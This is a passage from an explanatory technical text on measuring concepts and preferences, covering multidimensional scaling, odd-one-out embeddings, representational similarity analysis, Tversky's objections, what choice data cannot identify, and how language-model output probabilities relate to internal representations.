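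Take three items, with A and B at a distance of 3, B and C at 4, and A and C at 5. The first step is to square the distances, which gives 9, 16 and 25. The second step is double centering. From each squared distance, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column in the table, add the average of the whole table, and multiply the result by −½. For A and B, the row and column averages are 11.33 and 8.33, and the overall average is 11.11, so the entry is −½ × (9 − 11.33 − 8.33 + 11.11), or −0.22. The full table is

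| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.78 | −0.22 | −5.56 |
| B | −0.22 | 2.78 | −2.56 |
| C | −5.56 | −2.56 | 8.11 |

Every row and column adds up to zero, apart from rounding. The entries are now dot products of the points' positions, measured from the center of the map. You get the dot product of two positions by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding up the results. The entry for A and C is strongly negative because they lie on opposite sides of the center.

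The third step is to find the table's eigenvectors, the directions that multiplication by the table stretches without turning. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue is the factor by which it is stretched. Here the nonzero eigenvalues are about 12.96 and 3.70, so the points need two dimensions. Each of these two eigenvectors, scaled to length 1 and then multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of every point. A is at (2.15, 1.07), B at (0.66, −1.53) and C at (−2.81, 0.46). The distances between these points are again 3, 4 and 5.

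To make a simpler map, a researcher keeps only the dimensions with the largest eigenvalues. In this example, the first dimension's eigenvalue is 78 percent of the total. Keeping only that dimension leaves A and C 4.96 apart but reduces the distance between A and B from 3 to 1.49. Dropping dimensions this way tends to preserve large distances better than small ones.

Some tables of dissimilarities don't fit any map. Suppose A and B were 1 apart, B and C 1 apart, and A and C 3 apart. No triangle has sides of those lengths, and the second eigenvalue would be −0.83, which has no real square root. A few small negative eigenvalues may come from noise, but large ones mean the dissimilarities are not straight-line distances.

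### Using only the order of the distances

Classical MDS uses the sizes of the dissimilarities, but on a rating scale from 1 to 7, the step from 1 to 2 may not mean the same as the step from 6 to 7. Nonmetric MDS uses only the order of the dissimilarities. According to Meulman's *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, it began with two papers that Shepard published in 1962. Kruskal's *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis* (1964) then formulated it as minimizing a precise measure of misfit, called stress.

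The computer starts with a trial map and compares its distances with the order in the data. Suppose people judge wolf and dog the most similar pair, then dog and teapot, then wolf and teapot, but the trial map puts these pairs at distances of 2, 5 and 4. The last two are in the wrong order. The closest set of numbers that doesn't contradict the data is 2, 4.5 and 4.5. Stress is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two sets, divided by the summed squared distances on the map:

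stress = √( (0² + 0.5² + 0.5²) / (2² + 5² + 4²) ) = 0.11

The computer then moves the points slightly to reduce the stress and repeats the process until it can find no further improvement.

The order of the similarities can be enough to constrain a map when there are many pairs. Twenty items form 190 pairs, but a flat map of them has only 40 coordinates to adjust, so most arrangements would put many pairs in the wrong order. With only three items, some arrangement along a line fits any order perfectly, so a stress of zero is no evidence that the map is right.

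Adding dimensions never raises the lowest possible stress, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. Van der Klis and Tellings describe the elbow method, in which researchers plot stress against the number of dimensions and stop where the curve flattens. Kruskal rated a stress of 0.20 as poor, 0.10 as fair and 0.05 as good. NCSS's *Multidimensional Scaling*, a manual for a statistics program, repeats these ratings but mentions more recent warnings against fixed cutoffs. Marjieh and colleagues used a threshold of 0.20, which gave them four dimensions.

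A stricter method hides some of the similarities, fits maps with different numbers of dimensions to the rest, and keeps the number that best predicts the hidden ones. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulations, its version of this method recovered the true number of dimensions more accurately than two common alternatives, one of them an elbow rule. On real data from people, animals' brains and neural networks, the selected number ranged from 2 to 268. A two-dimensional map of such data may therefore leave out most of the structure.

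### Odd-one-out choices and dimensions with names

A map from MDS shows that a dog is closer to a cow than to a car, but it doesn't show why. As Mahner and colleagues point out, the reason could be that dogs and cows are alive, that they are natural, or that they have similar shapes. The axes don't help much, because rotating the whole map leaves every distance unchanged.

*Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) introduced SPoSE, a method for finding dimensions that people can name. Online workers saw unlabeled photographs of three objects and chose the odd one out. The third object changes which properties matter. Given a tomato, milk and a table, people may group the tomato with the milk because both are food. If wine replaces the table, they may group the milk with the wine instead. The study used 1,854 objects and about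 1.45 million triples, roughly 0.13 percent of all those possible.

SPoSE gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists. Suppose there are two dimensions, one for being an animal and one for being found in homes. A wolf has the values (2, 0), a dog (1, 1) and a teapot (0, 1). The similarity is then 2 for wolf and dog, 1 for dog and teapot, and 0 for wolf and teapot. Choosing the odd one out amounts to choosing the most similar pair, and SPoSE applies softmax to the three similarities:

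P(wolf and dog) = e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67

The other two pairs have probabilities of 0.24 and 0.09, so the teapot is the odd one out about two thirds of the time, the wolf about a quarter, and the dog about a tenth.

The computer adjusts all the lists to make the observed choices as likely as possible, with a penalty proportional to the sum of all the values. This penalty pushes small values to zero, so the lists become sparse, meaning that most entries are zero or close to it. Together with the ban on negative numbers, it largely removes the freedom to rotate the axes. Rotating the small example by 45 degrees would give either the teapot or the wolf a negative value, depending on the direction. The penalty also helps to choose among the remaining arrangements. The points (2, 0) and (1.41, 1.41) are equally far from the origin, but the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 2.83, so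 the penalty favors putting an object on a single axis where the choices allow it.

Each dimension then has high values for a limited group of objects, and a researcher can look for what its members have in common. There would be no such group if every object had a sizable positive or negative value on every dimension. *VICE* (Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) reports that people could give SPoSE's dimensions coherent labels, such as being an animal, being a tool and being made of metal.

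Zheng and colleagues began with 90 dimensions and kept 49 after discarding those that had shrunk almost to zero. A typical object had nonzero values on 14 of them. On new triples, the method correctly predicted 63.7 percent of choices, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The best possible score was 67.3 percent because people disagreed about many triples.

The dimensions' names are less reliable than the predictions. When the researchers repeated the fit from different random starting points, about 39 dimensions on average had a close match in another run. The remaining ten or so depended partly on chance. Muttenthaler and colleagues made the results more reproducible by estimating the uncertainty of each value and keeping only dimensions that clearly applied to more than five objects.

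### Comparing two maps

A researcher comparing a model's map with a human one has to ignore differences that have no meaning, such as which way up each map is. Procrustes alignment shifts both maps so that their centers coincide, then rotates one, flipping it if necessary, to minimize the sum of squared distances between matching items. Some versions also rescale that map, which lets a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 match one with sides of 6, 8 and 10 perfectly. The distances that remain after alignment show which items are in different places on the two maps.

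Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the tables of distances directly, without a map. The researcher lists the distances between all pairs of items for the model, lists them in the same order for people, and correlates the two lists. Distances of 3, 4 and 5 have a correlation of 1 with distances of 6, 8 and 10, but only 0.5 with distances of 4, 3 and 5. Because it doesn't require matching dimensions, RSA can compare a language model's ratings with brain recordings.

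Two distance tables can correlate highly just because they share a few broad divisions between items. Suppose the items are ten animals and ten tools. In both tables, distances average 1 within a group and 3 between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each average. Even if the variation around those averages is unrelated in the two tables, RSA gives a correlation of about 0.80. Repeating the analysis with only the animals would give a correlation near zero, because the tables agree only on the difference between animals and tools.

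RSA can also miss real agreement about a minor property. To test whether size influences similarity, a researcher must compare a table of size differences with a similarity table that also reflects every other property. In simulations, Mahner and colleagues could detect such properties at much higher levels of noise when they first split the similarities into separate dimensions.

Any score also needs a human benchmark. When Marjieh and colleagues compared similarity ratings with judgments about the made-up enzyme, the two human tables correlated at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and only 0.36 for vegetables. A language model whose vegetable map correlated at 0.4 with one human table would agree with that table about as well as the other human table does.

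### Tversky's objection to distances

All these maps assume that dissimilarity behaves like distance. A distance must satisfy three axioms: every item is at distance zero from itself and no closer to anything else (minimality), the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A (symmetry), and the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C (the triangle inequality). In 1977 Tversky argued that human similarity judgments violate all three.

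Tversky's best-known example violates symmetry: people considered North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. His counterexample to the triangle inequality was that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to the Soviet Union because of its politics, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union were hardly similar at all. Minimality fails if people recognize some items more reliably than others, as the model in the first example recognized wolves more reliably than dogs.

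Tversky proposed counting features instead of using distances. Similarity increases with the features that two things share and decreases with those that only one of them has, and the unshared features of the first thing mentioned count for more. Suppose people know of three features that North Korea and China share, one that only North Korea has and five that only China has. If unshared features have a weight of 0.5 for the country mentioned first and 0.2 for the second, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, while the similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 2.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

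Defenders of maps can attribute much of the asymmetry to bias. In Shepard and Luce's choice model, a chooser biased toward answering "wolf" may call dogs wolves more often than it calls wolves dogs, even though the similarity is the same both ways. This explanation works only if the product of the confusion rates going around any three items is the same in both directions, and De Soete found tables in which it isn't.

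The zero point of a similarity rating is arbitrary, so we can add a constant to every dissimilarity. Dissimilarities of 1, 1 and 3 violate the triangle inequality, but adding 1 to each gives 2, 2 and 4, which satisfy it. A large enough constant always removes the violations without changing the order of the ratings, so that order alone can't disprove the triangle inequality. However, the adjusted distances may need more dimensions.

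SPoSE avoids part of the problem because dot products don't have to obey all the axioms. If one dimension stands for being in the Caribbean and another for being communist, Jamaica has the values (1, 0), Cuba (1, 1) and the Soviet Union (0, 1). Cuba has a similarity of 1 to each of the other two, while Jamaica and the Soviet Union have a similarity of 0 to each other. But dot products are symmetric, so they cannot represent the judgments about China and North Korea without an added bias.

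*Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* extends Shepard's argument from regions of a space to sets that don't need a map, such as all the things that share a feature, and derives a version of Tversky's feature counting as a special case. On this view, a map is a good summary of items that vary continuously, such as colors, but lists of features may suit countries better.

Tversky also found that people's judgments of similarity depend on which other items they are offered. When asked which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, people tended to choose Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, they tended to choose Hungary. This reversal violates IIA, so no single map with fixed distances can produce it under Luce's formula. Researchers who map a language model's concepts therefore need to compare each pair of items in many different sets, as Zheng and colleagues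 did with people.

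## What choice data cannot determine

More comparisons make a scale or a map less noisy, but some of its features would remain unknown even with unlimited data. This happens whenever two different answers predict the same choices. Statisticians call such a feature not identifiable. To determine it, the researcher needs another kind of data or an extra assumption.

### The zero point

Suppose a Bradley–Terry fit gives a parrot a score of 2, a hamster 1 and a pencil 0. Adding 10 to every score, or subtracting 10, leaves the differences unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. The chooser may therefore want all three things or none of them. Cattelan notes that two people can make identical choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes every item.

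The zero point can matter for behavior outside the comparisons. For example, a robot in a maze should leave as soon as it can if each step has a value of −1, but it should never leave if each step has a value of +1. Under either value, any two ten-step walks have equal totals, so comparing them can't show which value is right. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that this can happen in any task whose length varies.

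Offering "nothing" as an option can solve the problem. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied how well choices and behavior determine a reward function, which assigns a value to each step an agent takes. They showed that if choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula at a known temperature, comparisons between sequences of every length, including an empty one, determine the value of every possible step. A researcher studying a language model could include the outcome "nothing changes" and measure the values of other outcomes relative to it.

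### The unit

*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying every score and all the noise by the same positive number also leaves every choice unchanged. Researchers therefore set the amount of noise by convention, and the fitted scores measure preferences relative to that noise. Suppose a model chooses a parrot over a hamster with probability 0.73, which is log-odds of about 1 nat. Doubling the temperature halves the log-odds and lowers the probability to 0.62. The fitted gap between the parrot and the hamster also halves, although the model's logits haven't changed.

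This makes it hard to compare the strength of two models' preferences. If one model's utilities are spread twice as widely as another's, its preferences may be stronger, or it may answer more consistently. Tuning tends to concentrate a model's probabilities, so it could widen the spread without changing what the model prefers. The order of the outcomes, the ratios of the gaps between utilities and the correlation between two models' utilities are safer to use, because multiplying one model's utilities by a positive number doesn't affect them. The ratios can still change if a model answers some questions less consistently than others.

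The ratios also depend on the assumed formula for the noise. Skalse and colleagues point out that a researcher can infer the sizes of the gaps from inconsistent choices only if that formula is right.

If the options include gambles, we can replace the assumption about noise with one about how the chooser treats risk. Suppose a chooser is indifferent between getting a hamster for sure and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of a parrot and a 30 percent chance of a pencil. If the chooser maximizes expected utility, the hamster's utility is 70 percent of the way from the pencil's to the parrot's. A full set of such preferences determines all the utilities, up to the choice of zero and unit.

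Song and colleagues instead use a quantity that varies continuously and affects the choice, such as money added to one option. The amount that makes the two options equally attractive measures the gap between them in dollars, and the researcher doesn't need to know the exact shape of the noise. But the amounts must cover a wide enough range. If the gap is worth $1, the noise is worth at most $1 either way, and the added amounts are always between $2 and $5, then the money decides every choice and the researcher can't recover the gap from the data. Exchange rates between outcomes use a similar idea. Measuring gaps in dollars still doesn't put two models on a common scale unless a dollar matters equally to both.

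### Correlated values and separate groups

Thurstone's complete law allows the momentary values of two options to rise and fall together. We can't tell from choices alone which outcomes a model values together in this way, though it would be useful to know. Cattelan gives an example with three options in which two versions with the same average values predict the same choices. In one, every value has a variance of 1 and the values are independent. In the other, the variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, with a covariance of 0.125 between the first and second options, 0.375 between the second and third, and 0 between the first and third.

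The variance of the difference between two options' values is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. In both versions, the variance of the difference is 2 for every pair. Choices and rankings depend only on differences, so the two versions predict the same results if the average values are the same. Yet the correlation between the second and third options is 0 in one version and 0.27 in the other. It is −0.61 in a third version that fits equally well, which has variances of 1.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and covariances of −0.125 between the first and second options, −0.375 between the second and third, and 0 between the first and third.

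Researchers usually add constraints, such as setting all the variances to 1, and the estimated correlations then depend on those constraints. Separate ratings of each option, collected on the same occasions, could provide the missing information.

Scores are also comparable only if a chain of comparisons connects the options. Suppose a researcher asks a model to compare pets with pets and laws with laws, but never a pet with a law. Adding 10 to the score of every law changes no prediction about these comparisons, so the researcher can't tell from the data whether the model prefers a parrot to a new tax. A comparison between one pet and one law would link the two scales.

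But one link may not be enough for a finite answer. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 result that the maximum-likelihood scores are finite only if, however one divides the options into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. If the laws win every comparison with the pets, the estimated distance between the groups is infinite.

### Rotated maps

Similarity data also cannot determine the directions of a map's axes. Suppose a map places a mouse at (−1, −1), a cow at (1, −1), a wasp at (−1, 1) and a bear at (1, 1). The horizontal axis seems to represent size and the vertical axis danger. Turning the map by 45 degrees puts the mouse and the bear at opposite ends of the horizontal axis, and the cow and the wasp at opposite ends of the vertical one. A researcher might now call the horizontal axis "strength" and struggle to name the other. All the distances between the animals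 stay the same, as they would in a mirror image of the map.

Classical MDS chooses the axes along which the points are most spread out, but in this example the spread is the same in every direction. Even when one direction has the largest spread, that doesn't show that people or models use it as a separate property.

Naming a direction therefore requires outside evidence. A researcher could collect ratings of each animal's size and find the direction in which those ratings increase most steadily. This works however the map is rotated, and the researcher can test the result on ratings of new animals. The choice of animals also matters, because if every large animal in the study were dangerous, the same direction would predict both size and danger.

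Some methods, including SPoSE, choose axes by a statistical rule. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) uses independent component analysis, which looks for directions in which the points vary independently of each other. Theory and experiments on neural networks' internal representations suggest that this can remove nearly all the freedom to rotate the axes. Their order and signs remain arbitrary, and the method doesn't name them. It would fail if the points followed a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, because every rotation would then look the same.

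### Mixtures of contexts

A model's preferences may vary between contexts, such as different prompts. Averaging over contexts can then produce a preference cycle that doesn't occur in any single context, just as pooling different people's rankings can.

Averaging across contexts can also hide preferences completely. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C and A over C with probability 0.9 each in one context, and with probability 0.1 each in another. If the contexts are equally common, every average is 0.5, the same as for a model that answers at random.

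The order of the options is also a context. Suppose a model favors the parrot over the hamster by 1 nat, but also favors whichever option comes first by 2 nats. It chooses the parrot with a probability of 0.95 when the parrot comes first and 0.27 when the hamster does. Pooling the answers from both orders prevents the bias from favoring either animal, but it makes the preference look weaker than it is, because the average probability of 0.61 corresponds to a gap of only 0.45 nats. Averaging the two log-odds, 3 and −1, recovers the true gap of 1 nat.

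The best fix is to record the context of each answer and fit each context separately. If the contexts are unknown, the pooled choices may still contain enough information to recover each scale. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that the choice probabilities for every pair among five or more items almost always determine a mixture of two Bradley–Terry scales. Four items are too few because each scale has three free scores and the proportion in which they are mixed is a seventh unknown, but there are only six pairs. With five items there are nine unknowns and ten pairs.

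"Almost always" allows for exceptions, such as two equally common scales with opposite preferences. In that case, every pair has a probability of 0.5 whether the preferences are strong or weak. The proof also assumes exact probabilities and doesn't establish how many answers a researcher would need in practice.

Several answers from the same context provide more information than the same number of answers from separate contexts. In the example with opposite preferences, a model asked two questions in the same context chooses A over B and B over C 41 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a model that answers at random. Full rankings also help, because all the comparisons in a ranking come from one context. Fang and colleagues report that full rankings of ten items almost always determine a mixture of up to 24 Plackett–Luce scales.

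### Preferences and decision rules

Every method so far assumes that a chooser tends to pick what it values more. Suppose a model always picks a parrot over a pencil. Three possible explanations fit every answer: the model values the parrot more and picks what it values more, it values the pencil more and consistently picks what it values less, or it values neither and has a fixed habit of answering "parrot".

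Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalized this argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They described an agent by a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns rewards into actions. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. Observing the agent in more situations doesn't necessarily help, because a planner can account for its behavior there too.

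Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify an agent's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes only a short extra instruction, so the explanation that an agent pursues certain goals is about as simple as the explanation that it pursues the opposite goals badly. The fixed habit is among the simplest explanations because it needs only a description of the behavior.

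They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated. It would have to specify each of a person's biases and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is informal, and the whole result depends on using a reasonable programming language.

The difference between the explanations matters because, although they predict the same choices now, they predict different ones if the planner changes. If training removed the model's mistakes, a model that valued parrots would still choose them, but a model that valued pencils would switch to pencils. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers need normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake or which values are plausible. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when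 someone else is acting irrationally, but it is less clear that these assumptions suit a language model.

Values can remain ambiguous even if the decision rule is known. Suppose a ticket gives a parrot or a hamster with equal chances, and a model's choices show that the ticket is worth 1. The parrot and the hamster could be worth 1 each, or 2 and 0, or 0 and 2. If the ticket changed to always give a parrot, it would be worth 1, 2 or 0, depending on which of these is true. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when an environment's chances change in enough places, the rewards learned from behavior in the old environment may put almost no limits on what is best in the new one.

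Varying the chances in the experiment would resolve the ambiguity in this example. More generally, Skalse and colleagues show that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each kind rules out possibilities that the other allows. Some ambiguity is harmless. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) notes that comparisons between complete courses of events can determine the best behavior without determining a unique reward, if the person comparing them sees everything that happens and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

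### From probabilities to internal representations

Researchers can also look inside a language model, which could help rule out some explanations of its choices. It is therefore useful to know how much the output probabilities reveal about the internal representations. This is known precisely for the last step of the computation.

A language model represents the text so far, x, as a list of m numbers, f(x), just before it computes the logits. Each token y also has a list of m numbers, its output vector g(y). The token's logit is the dot product f(x)·g(y), and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

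Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a theorem about models of this form, which include GPT-2 and GPT-3. Suppose two models have the same vocabulary and the same m, and give every token the same probability after every text. Then, under a diversity condition, their representations are related by

f(x) = A f′(x)

where A is a single invertible matrix, the same for every text. Multiplying by A can rotate, stretch or skew the representations, but it never merges two different ones. The output vectors, measured as differences from a reference token, are related by the inverse transpose of A, which undoes the effect on the logits.

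The diversity condition requires both the texts' representations and the differences between output vectors to span all m dimensions. This takes at least m + 1 tokens. Modern language models usually have enough, since they typically have far more tokens than dimensions.

In the proof, the log-odds of token a over token b equal (g(a) − g(b))·f(x). Both models give the same probabilities, so they also give the same log-odds. A set of m suitable pairs of tokens gives m equations for the m numbers in f(x). Solving them expresses each representation in one model as a fixed linear function of the corresponding representation in the other.

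Linear transformations preserve parallelism, so if the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, it is also parallel in the other. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to models that don't meet the diversity condition and shows that, under suitable conditions, either all models with the same probabilities have such a linear property or none do.

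Choice data cannot determine the distances between a model's representations of texts. Suppose a model represents a text about a wolf as (1, 0), one about a dog as (1, 1) and one about a teapot as (3, 0). The wolf text is 1 away from the dog text and 2 away from the teapot text. If we multiply the second coordinate of every text by ten and divide the second coordinate of every output vector by ten, the dog text moves to (1, 10) and the other two stay where they are. An output vector of (0.5, 2) becomes (0.5, 0.2), and its dot product with the dog text is still 2.5. Every dot product stays the same, and so does every probability, but the wolf text's nearest neighbor is now the teapot text.

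A map based on straight-line distances between internal representations therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. One way to avoid this is to measure distances between the output probabilities themselves. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, used the Fisher–Rao distance, which for two lists of probabilities p and q is

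d = 2 arccos( Σ_i √(p_i q_i) )

The distance between two lists of output probabilities is 0 if the lists are identical and 3.14 if they have no options in common. Picozzi gave the same texts to ten language models and, for each model, ranked the pairs of texts from closest to farthest. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.88 using distances between output probabilities and 0.62 using distances between representations in the middle of the network. Some similarity in outputs is expected, because all the models learned to predict ordinary text. The result suggests that distances between outputs are a more reproducible basis for a map, but it does not show that they match a model's internal processing.

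### The importance of very unlikely options

The theorem requires identical probabilities, which separately trained models never have. Whether models with nearly identical probabilities have nearly equivalent representations depends on how one measures the difference between the probabilities.

The usual measure of how much two models' choice probabilities differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_i p_i ln(p_i/q_i), averaged over inputs, where p_i and q_i are the probabilities the two models give to option i. Ordinary training and standard distillation both minimize a version of it. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose KL divergence is arbitrarily small but whose representations are far from being linear transformations of each other. This is possible because the divergence weights each option by its probability,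 so very unlikely options hardly affect it.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compared KL divergence with the logit distance. To compute the logit distance, subtract the average logit from each model's logits, add up the squared differences between the two models, average over inputs, and take the square root. It gives rare options as much weight as common ones. The two measures satisfy

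d_logit² ≥ 2 d_KL

and, if neither model ever gives an option a probability below τ, where τ is less than one third,

d_logit² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) d_KL

The first inequality means that models with similar logits always have a small KL divergence. The second limits how far apart the logits can be when the KL divergence is small, but the limit is very loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ can be at most 0.00001, and the factor in front of d_KL is then about 53 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 would therefore guarantee only that the squared logit distance is below 53,000.

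Suppose one model gives "wolf" a probability of 0.7, "dog" almost 0.3 and "teapot" one in a million. Another gives "teapot" one in a billion and is otherwise almost identical. The KL divergence between them is about 0.000006, but the squared logit distance is about 32. The Fisher–Rao distance is only 0.002, so Picozzi's measure is also barely affected by this difference. Distances between outputs don't provide a single natural map, because different distances can weight unlikely options very differently.

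A small logit distance does guarantee similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues measured similarity by the mean canonical correlation, which equals 1 when one model's representations are an exact linear transformation of the other's. They proved that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d_logit² / (m μ)

where μ is the variance of one model's logits in the least variable of the m directions they use. The guarantee is weak if the logits hardly vary in one of these directions.

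They then tested the theory with distillation. In one experiment, large networks learned to recognize 33 classes of birds and an attribute of each bird, such as crest color. Other networks learned to imitate their class predictions by minimizing either the KL divergence or the differences between logits. The researchers then measured how accurately a linear classifier could read the attributes from each network's representations. Guessing would be right about 3 percent of the time.

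| Network | Classes correct | Attributes correct | Mean canonical correlation with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 92% | |
| Imitator, KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Imitator, absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Imitator, squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

The network trained on KL divergence classified slightly more accurately than the original, but its representations had lost almost all the linearly readable information about attributes. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of photographs in 100 categories, all three imitators were again about equally accurate, but the correlation was 0.52 with KL divergence and about 0.77 with either kind of logit difference.

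Nielsen and colleagues have not yet run these experiments on language models. They note that other researchers have found linearly similar representations in networks with ordinary training, perhaps because of how networks learn early on. The theory therefore implies only that similar answers don't guarantee similar representations, not that language models with similar answers usually have different ones.

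Very unlikely options may contain much of the information about a language model's internal geometry, but they are the hardest to measure because samples rarely include them and their logits are noisy. A company that reveals only the most probable tokens hides the unlikely ones completely. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that noise is also a problem in distillation, where matching the logits of unlikely options can preserve useful structure or copy meaningless variation.

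## Evidence from the probabilities of unchosen answers

Before reading the probability of an unchosen answer, a researcher has to decide whether and how to show the model the options. This decision can change the probabilities so much that two researchers could recover quite different concepts and values from the same model.

### Ways to read the probabilities

Suppose the question is "Which animal howls at the moon?" and the options are "wolf", "dog" and "teapot". *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares three formats. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the researcher calculates the probability that the model continues with each option's full text. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt also lists the options with letters, and the researcher compares the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C". In a hybrid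 format, the prompt lists the options without letters, and the researcher calculates the probability of each option's full text. A researcher can also ask a separate yes/no question about each option, or leave a blank and record what the model fills in.

Scoring the full text favors short answers, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Dividing the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters reduces this bias. Full-text scoring also favors common words. Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.01 without it, while "wolf" has 0.01 after the question and 0.001 without it. "Dog" is more probable after the question, but the question makes "wolf" ten times as likely and "dog" only twice as likely. The logarithm of this factor is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is 2.30 for "wolf" and 0.69 for "dog".

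Letters mostly avoid these problems, but a model may favor a letter or a position. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight small tuned models. On one set of two-option questions, the smallest model chose the right answer 97.5 percent of the time when it came first and 0.5 percent when it came second. It scored 47.6 percent in the cloze format, which is no better than guessing. Its letter choices therefore reflected little except a preference for the first position. Across all the models and sets of questions, the models kept the same answer in only 45 percent of cases when the options were reversed.

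Averaging over option positions doesn't make the cloze and letter formats agree. Abbas and colleagues measured how compression, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, changed each model's accuracy. Given the noise in the data, the changes in the two formats could have had a correlation of about 0.77. The actual correlation was 0.10, and it was only 0.13 when every option appeared once in each position. For one model, compression seemed to raise accuracy by 9.8 points in the cloze format and lower it by 13.6 points in the letter format.

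Larger models are better at answering with option letters. Qian and colleagues tested 26 base models with two billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and three with at least seven billion. The researchers preferred formats whose scores rose steadily during training, stood out clearly from guessing and ranked the models consistently. The cloze format worked better for the smaller models, and the multiple-choice format became more competitive for the larger ones. The extreme position effects in very small models are therefore weak evidence about leading models. But if a researcher uses the best format for each model, some of the differences between the models' maps may come from the formats.

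Letter probabilities can also mislead when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out that these probabilities come from the first token of the reply, so they don't measure the probability of the model's final answer. Researchers often divide each letter's probability by the total for all the letters, which can hide how small that total is. Suppose a model almost always begins with a reasoning marker, as one did in Ansari's tests, and gives "A" a probability of only 0.0002 and "B" 0.0001. Dividing by their total would turn these into 0.67 and 0.33.

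### Synonyms that compete for probability

In the cloze format, a model can also split its probability between several ways of saying the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't on the list. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) gives a numerical example in which a model is asked who barks and assigns 0.3 to "dog", 0.3 to "puppy" and 0.4 to "cat". If the only options are "dog" and "cat", the model appears to choose "cat", although it gave "dog" and "puppy" a combined 0.6.

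Holtzman and colleagues proposed PMI as a remedy and tested it on the largest GPT-3 model, which OpenAI released in 2020. PMI raised accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 percent on a set of science questions, but lowered it from 57.6 to 53.5 percent on a test of choosing how a passage continues.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) later showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that synonyms often matter less than this suggests, because their total probability can't exceed what the model gives to unlisted answers. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of that went to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be 0.45, still below "whirlpool bath". Listing the options in the prompt also moves probability onto them. When the prompt listed the options and included two solved examples, synonyms could have changed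 tuned models' answers in at most 5 percent of cases.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that PMI generally lowered accuracy for models that benefited from seeing the options. They suggest that PMI creates a new kind of competition, in which an answer that suits many questions gets a low score because it is probable even without the question.

Synonyms can distort the log-odds of unchosen answers much more easily than they can change which answer the model chooses. In the same example, if "coffee cup" has a probability of 0.001, the log-odds of "whirlpool bath" over "coffee cup" are 6.3 nats. If the remaining 0.099 all belonged to synonyms of "coffee cup", the true log-odds would be only 1.7 nats. A map based on unlikely options can therefore be badly wrong even when synonyms couldn't change the model's answer.

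### Access to probabilities, and the effect of tuning

Companies increasingly withhold token probabilities for their leading models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities) unless they turn reasoning off. As of October 2026, developers could turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, then the most capable of these models. A request can return at most 20 candidate tokens at each position, according to EvoLink's *GPT All-Model API*, a reseller's manual.

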